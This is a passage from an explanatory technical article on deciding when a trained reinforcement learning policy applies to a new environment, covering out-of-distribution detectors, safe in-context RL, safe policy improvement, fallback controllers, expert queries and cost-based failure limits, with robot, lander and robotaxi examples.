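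PEDM had the highest AUROC for all three changes in dynamics, but it was very slow to raise an alarm because its threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal data. For the sudden change, a detector based on statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 and reacted after 27 steps, about half a second in the simulator. The fastest detector for the last fault had an AUROC of 0.470, which is no better than chance, so its short delay is meaningless.

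Lower thresholds cause more false alarms. If 5% of normal steps exceed the threshold, a normal 500-step episode contains about 25 false alarms. An operator who wants at most one false alarm in 20 episodes should calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each normal episode, though this slows detection.

Small changes are much harder to detect. The sudden change in the table multiplied every movement of the lander by 2.2. Mittag and colleagues found that with a multiplier of 1.15, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.608 and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose to 69.5%. This kind of check would probably miss a customer who slightly understated a parcel's weight.

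They also found that some detectors appear to work because their scores rise during every episode, with or without a fault. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared its scores after the fault with its earlier scores, but only 0.539 when they compared them with normal scores from the same time steps. The figures in the table use the second comparison.

The same researchers got better results in a larger study. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. Their new detector, ACTI, uses one model to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one. It calculates the difference between how well the two models fit, measures how far that difference is from normal for that point in the episode,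 and averages the result over the last 20 steps. ACTI had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. At 95% detection, ACTI's false-alarm rate was 12.8%.

The second model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and reacted sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. At a middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to ACTI's AUROC, while taking the action into account added only 0.010 across all levels.

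These averages cover only the four faults that met the study's conditions in all six environments. Three corrupt the sensor readings and the fourth jams the controls. The averages exclude sudden and gradual changes in dynamics, which met the conditions in only three environments. The 0.958 is therefore weak evidence that ACTI would detect a heavier load or a slippery floor.

### Detecting only harmful changes

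A detector that responds to every change will also raise alarms about harmless ones, since a policy can still work in an out-of-distribution context. Farid and colleagues' task-driven detector avoids this by measuring how poorly the policy performs in completed episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training gives an upper limit C̄ on the policy's average cost in the training distribution, which is wrong with probability at most δ. The robot then works in n new environments and records its average cost C′. The detector reports a harmful change if

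C′ − √[ln(1/δ′) / 2n] > C̄,

where the square root is the Hoeffding margin and δ′ is its error probability. A false alarm requires an error in either the training limit or the margin, so its probability is at most δ + δ′. A matching test with a lower limit on the training cost can establish that performance is no worse than in training. If neither test succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with C̄ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. For a total false-alarm probability of 5%, δ′ is 0.04 and the margin for ten attempts is 0.40, so at least six of the ten must fail before the detector responds. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector responded after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. However, the guarantee applies only to a batch of fixed size, so an operator who checked after every attempt would have to allow for the repeated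 tests.

The advantage was clearest with a simulated drone. In one new arrangement of obstacles, the drone's average cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors, which use the outputs of the policy's neural network, classified 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as out of distribution. The task-driven detector did so for 0.1%. On a real drone, it also detected strong wind from a fan, a feature missing from the policy's depth images. But it could not confirm a harmful change from only ten flights through gaps narrower than those in training.

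An operator could make this test more useful by replacing C̄ with the highest average cost the user will accept. The test would then directly check whether the policy applies, and the only remaining error would be δ′. It would still need completed episodes, including failures. A prediction-based detector can respond before a failure, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs to avoid the failures, but the alarm would then depend on how accurate those predictions are.

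### Policies that infer the context

Some policies adapt to a context without being told what it is. SPARC, for example, estimated a car's features from the last 50 observations and actions. In-context reinforcement learning extends this idea across episodes. The neural network's weights stay fixed, but its input includes a growing history of states, actions and rewards, so its behaviour can improve as it gains experience in a new environment.

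It may also do damage while it gains that experience. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called SCARED, in which unsafe events have a cost and the user sets a budget d for each episode. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible subject to

E[cost of episode k] ≤ d for every test episode k.

Training penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget, and it increases the penalty according to the worst of them. A policy therefore can't make up for exceeding the budget in the first episode by staying well under it in later ones. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, so the user can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

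One test used a 9 × 9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. The agent knew its own position but had to discover the obstacles by hitting them. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges during testing. Moeini and colleagues found that rewards rose and costs fell as the history grew, and that nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal solution to the training problem respects the budget, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained network will do so in a new environment. The budget also limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it.

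Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a check on each action, called Q-Barrier. It predicts the future cost of several possible actions and makes the agent less likely to choose those that would exceed the remaining budget. On the hidden-obstacle grid, it raised average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut average cost from 1.66 to 0.87.

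With two simulated robots, however, Q-Barrier initially had a higher cost than SCARED. Its cost first fell below SCARED's in the third episode for one robot and in the second for the other, and from then on averaged 25% and 20% less, respectively. Kwon and colleagues limit the average cost over all episodes, which allows high costs in the early ones. They state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the complete system.

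The choice between these two limits can change whether a policy is judged acceptable. Suppose the budget is 5, and a policy has a cost of 20 in its first episode and 2 in each of the next nine. Its average cost of 3.8 is within the budget, but its first-episode cost is four times the budget. Only the first episode matters for a lander that descends once.

Judging an adaptive policy therefore has to include its performance before it has adapted. Engineers should start every test with an empty history and check each episode separately against the threshold. If the context can change during operation, some tests should change it after a long stable period, because the history is most misleading then. One step after a robot moves from pavement to grass, a 50-step history still contains 49 steps of pavement.

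## What to do when a policy is judged inapplicable

When an applicability check rejects a policy, the task still has to be done, whether that is landing a spacecraft or delivering a parcel. The operator can use a simpler controller, choose a different policy, ask an expert, or collect data and retrain. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can gather experience in the new environment first. Applicability checks also differ from other safe reinforcement learning methods in this respect.

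### Where applicability checks fit in safe reinforcement learning

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) lists several meanings of "safety" in this field: uncertainty about the environment's parameters, randomness within an environment, the ability to interrupt an agent, and exploration of a hazardous environment. An applicability check mainly concerns the first.

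Many methods constrain behaviour during training. In a constrained MDP, for example, the agent maximizes its return while keeping the expected cost of unsafe events within a set limit. Even when training succeeds, the constraint may hold only in environments like those used for training. GS and colleagues' car policy was trained under such a limit, but it failed in 74% of episodes once they added sensor noise. An applicability check is used after training to decide where to use a policy, whether or not it was trained under a constraint.

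*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that tests a policy with data from the environment where it will run. The algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes recorded under an existing policy to choose a new policy, and tests the new policy on the rest. It gives the same kind of guarantee as a Seldonian algorithm and, like one, it can return No Solution Found.

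During the test, the algorithm estimates the new policy's return without running it. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. For each action, the algorithm multiplies the episode's weight by the new policy's probability of choosing that action, divided by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy fires the lander's engine half the time and the new one fires it 80% of the time. Each firing multiplies the weight by 1.6 and each pause by 0.4. After 20 decisions, the weight can range from about 0.00000001 to 12,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Long episodes therefore require a lot of data.

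Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues, also learns from recorded episodes, but it changes the existing policy (the baseline) only where there is enough data. If an action was recorded fewer than N times in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Suppose the baseline goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and up with 0.2 in some state, and only right was recorded fewer than N times there. The new policy keeps 0.3 for right and gives the other 0.7 to whichever of left and up has the higher estimated value.

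With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [4V/(1−γ)] √[(2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)] − estimated gain over the baseline.

V is the largest possible size of the return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, N must be about 33 million to reduce the first term to 0.1. In practice, Laroche and colleagues treat N as an adjustable setting. They trained policies on 100,000 random datasets and found that SPIBB outperformed existing algorithms on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

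Two later papers relax the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the cut-off at N with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates the baseline from the data when nobody has a written version of it, as in crop management under human supervision.

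All these methods need episodes from the new environment, and an existing policy has to be good enough to collect them. A context check can be done before the first episode, which is essential for a lander that descends only once, but it needs stronger assumptions. Recorded episodes include the effects of wind and friction even if nobody measured them, so methods that use them mainly require that the environment doesn't change afterwards. A context check also requires that the listed features cover everything important and that performance in the tested contexts reliably predicts performance in the new one.

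### Using a fallback controller

The usual design for combining a learned controller with a trusted one is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, and a monitor that decides which is in control. DEPLOY-RL similarly switches to a conventional controller when its verdict is Abstain.

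*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to match the learned one's abilities. A delivery robot's fallback might only bring it to a stop. But the safe controller must be able to recover the system from the state in which it takes over. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to stabilize the system. A lander that is already falling too fast to brake is outside every controller's region of attraction.

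Engineers usually have to estimate this region. If the estimate is too large, the monitor may switch too late. If it is too small, the monitor switches earlier than necessary and loses performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) reduces this loss by certifying separate regions for different operating conditions in advance. While the robot runs, the monitor assembles the region that matches the current conditions and can also switch between several fallback controllers. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than 10% of the time between control commands. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

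Rejecting a policy before deployment avoids having to switch to a fallback mid-run, but the fallback also works only in some contexts. Gravity that is too strong for the policy may also be too strong for the fallback, so engineers have to test both in the same contexts.

Whenever engineers retrain a policy, they also have to recalibrate any gate that predicts its returns from context, because the gate's error margins come from tests of one particular policy. Runtime monitoring is meant to avoid this kind of rework. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety argument is supposed to depend on the gate, so that developers can retrain the policy without repeating the argument. It adds that a widely used way of certifying these systems does not allow this.

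### Choosing another policy from a library

A second policy may work where the first does not. In *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025) build a small library of policies by grouping tasks with similar known parameters and training one policy per group. They aim for at least one policy to come within ε of the best possible return in all but a fraction δ of tasks.

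In one example, five running tasks have target speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. Two policies, aimed at 11 and 21, can handle the first four tasks. The fifth task would spoil the training of either policy, so the method leaves it out. An operator whose target speed is 100 therefore needs a check that can reject every policy in the library.

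The coverage guarantee is weak. Even if some choice of groups would cover every task, the algorithm with a proven guarantee is sure to cover only about 63% of them, minus an allowance for sampling error. The proof also assumes that tasks differ only in their rewards, so it doesn't apply when gravity changes.

In a test with 30 training tasks and 20 new ones for a robot arm, the library of three policies reached a 60% success rate after a short period of learning on the new tasks. The best alternative reached 44% after the same amount of learning. Ge and colleagues also tested the library without further learning, but in those tests they selected whichever policy performed best. An operator who has only the context doesn't know which policy that is. They could run a few trial episodes with each one, but only if they have access to the new environment and can tolerate failures there. They could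 also apply a gate to each policy, but the chance of a false acceptance grows with the number of policies.

In *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2021) let the choice of policy vary from state to state. They use "context" to mean the current state, not fixed properties such as gravity. Their method requires a policy and a learned dynamics model for each earlier task, and all tasks must share the same states, actions and sub-goals.

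As the agent acts in the new environment, a neural network learns how much weight to give each model in each state. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and the agent observes a transition that has probability 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other. Bayes' rule gives them new weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and training moves the network's outputs towards these values. The agent can then follow the policies in proportion to their weights while it explores, or receive a bonus reward for actions that the highly weighted policies recommend.

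Gimelfarb and colleagues tested this in a maze, on a pole-balancing task with slippery and rough patches, and on a lander that received its entire reward at the end of the descent. The lander's library contained a policy for hovering, one for landing from a low height, and one for a craft with a tenth of the normal mass. The version with bonuses outperformed the other methods on all three problems.

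The maze had four rooms, and each earlier task matched one of them. When Gimelfarb and colleagues removed one of the four policies, every transfer method they tested performed worse than learning without any library. The weights always add to 1, so the method cannot reject every policy in the library. The researchers suggest adding a model learned from the new environment but did not test this.

### Asking an expert

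An expert can take over the task or advise on individual actions, but only if the expert is competent in the new environment and can respond in time. A lander descending to Mars can't wait for advice from Earth, because radio signals take minutes to arrive.

Deciding when to ask for help is also hard. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had mastered their training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones. At each step, the agent could act or hand control to a simulated expert and incur a penalty. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, over a range of penalties. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a suitable probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

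With all the practical methods, the agent chose when to ask for help without having practised with the expert or in the test environment. An ideal comparison agent that had done both often performed much better. The policy's confidence was a limited guide to when the agent needed help.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are permanent. They illustrate the difficulty with an environment where one action leads to high rewards forever and another leads to low rewards forever. An agent without prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and it can't recover if it tries the wrong one.

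In one algorithm, the agent first chooses a provisional action. It then finds the past state most similar to the current one in which an expert, called the mentor, recommended that action. If the distance between the two states exceeds a limit, the agent asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise it takes the provisional action, though it still asks occasionally at random so that it can keep learning.

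The proof assumes that advice for one state remains nearly as good in similar states. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and measures similarity perfectly, and that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known, sufficiently simple class of policies. Under these assumptions, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's own reward approaches zero over time, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for advice.

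However, questions can take a very long time to become rare. If n numbers describe the state and the agent runs for T steps, the bound on the share of steps on which it asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). For one number and a million steps, this factor is about 3%. For the lander's eight numbers and the same number of steps, it is about 46%, and constant factors could make the bound larger. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

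The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor. If the mentor would crash the lander under the new gravity, an agent that performs equally well will crash it too.

### Collecting data and retraining

Engineers can sometimes retrain without visiting the new environment. If the operator knows its gravity, engineers can set the simulator to that value and train a new policy in simulation. This works if the simulator is accurate and the task is solvable at that gravity. The new policy then needs testing, as the old one did.

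If the simulator is inadequate, the fallback controller or an expert can collect real data, which engineers can use for high confidence policy improvement or SPIBB. But a fallback that always takes the same action in a given state provides little information about the alternatives. SPIBB would copy the fallback wherever the other actions are missing from the data. Importance sampling would give zero weight to any new policy that never takes the recorded actions, and would underestimate its performance. The fallback therefore has to vary its actions, which introduces some risk.

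The amount of data matters too. Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 50 recorded episodes, no new policy passed their strictest test. With 900, improved policies passed, and with 5,000 the algorithm found an optimal policy. If the environment changes while the fallback is collecting data, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

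### Weighing the gain against the loss

Whether to refuse a policy depends on what the operator would do instead. Suppose that using the policy gains B over the fallback if it succeeds and loses L relative to the fallback if it fails. If the failure probability in this context is p, the expected advantage of using the policy is

(1 − p)B − pL.

This is positive when

p < B/(B + L).

Suppose a delivery robot's learned policy saves £2 compared with a slow fallback when the delivery succeeds, but costs £98 more than the fallback when the robot falls. The operator should use the policy if the robot falls in less than 2% of deliveries. Conversely, a 5% limit on failures implies that a failure costs 19 times as much as a success saves, because 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. A 1% limit implies a ratio of 99.

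B and L are measured relative to the fallback's average result, so the limit changes if the fallback sometimes fails too. Suppose a fall is worth £0, a delivery by the fallback £98, and a faster delivery by the policy £100. If the fallback never fails, the limit is 2%, as before. If it fails 5% of the time, its average value drops to £93.10. B is then £6.90 and L is £93.10, so the limit rises to 6.9%. If the two controllers' deliveries were worth the same, the rule would be to use whichever controller fails less often.

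For a single use, this rule needs the average failure probability, not an upper confidence bound. Suppose an operator thinks a policy's failure probability is equally likely to be 0% or 8%. The average is 4%, so the policy meets a 5% limit, although an upper bound of 8% would rule it out.

### When to use a fixed safety limit

The cost rule is less suitable when the loss is hard to estimate. If the loss from a failure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times the gain, the limit could range from 9% down to 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by treating reward and the number of questions as separate objectives, since it is unclear how to weigh one against the other.

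A fixed limit on failures is also better when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. A company might gain enough from faster deliveries to cover the cost of occasionally injuring a pedestrian, but the pedestrian has not agreed to that exchange. An outside inspector can also check a fixed limit more easily than a company's estimate of its own gains and losses.

Maximizing the average result can also be a poor strategy for someone who can't survive a bad one. A company with a thousand robots can tolerate some falls, but a space agency with one lander may lose its whole programme. Uncertainty about the failure probability also matters more when a policy is used repeatedly. In the example above, if the true probability is 8%, it will be 8% on every run in that context, and a company that deploys a thousand robots at once could have about 80 failures. Using an upper confidence bound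 on the failure probability guards against this.

Fixed limits also have a weakness if they apply only to the policy. If the policy fails 6% of the time in some context and the fallback fails 20% of the time, a 5% limit leads the operator to choose the more dangerous controller. The same limit should therefore apply to the fallback. If neither controller meets it, the operator should cancel the task if possible, or otherwise choose the safer of the two. If both meet it, the operator can use the cost rule to choose between them.

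### The objection that refusal looks like safety

The main objection to applicability checks is that a check can avoid false acceptances by rejecting almost everything. Thomas and colleagues' strictest test avoided errors this way with 50 episodes. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, two competing methods relied on a safety test that failed every time.

Operators can answer this objection by reporting three figures together: the failure rate when the gate accepts the policy, the share of contexts it accepts (its coverage), and the fallback's failure rate in the contexts it refuses. If these are f, c and b, the failure rate of the whole system is

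cf + (1 − c)b.

The table applies this formula to an invented policy that fails in 10% of runs if the operator uses it everywhere.

| Gate | Coverage | Failures when accepted | System failures if the fallback fails 1% of the time | System failures if the fallback fails 6% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | none | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Cautious | 10% | 1% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| Permissive | 80% | 4% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
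| Accepts everything | 100% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With the better fallback, the cautious gate is safer than the permissive one but no safer than refusing everything. With the worse fallback, the permissive gate is the safest option, even though its accepted runs fail four times as often as the cautious gate's. Danesh and colleagues include similar extremes in their benchmark, with one agent that always acts alone and another that always defers to the expert. A gate is worth using only if it beats both extremes when the operator counts costs as well as failures.

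Engineers have to measure the fallback's failure rate in the contexts that the gate refused, because those may be harder than average for any controller. To estimate how many refusals were unnecessary, they also have to run the policy in a sample of those contexts, preferably in a simulator.

On November 18, 2026, Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that Waymo had suspended its driverless taxi service in San Francisco after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and blocked traffic. Five days later, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, Waymo paused all service in the city before the next storms arrived. The second pause used a known context, the forecast, to prevent failures instead of reacting to them. It also reduced coverage to zero, including on any streets that stayed dry. To judge whether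 the pause made people safer, one would need to know how the passengers travelled instead and how risky those journeys were.
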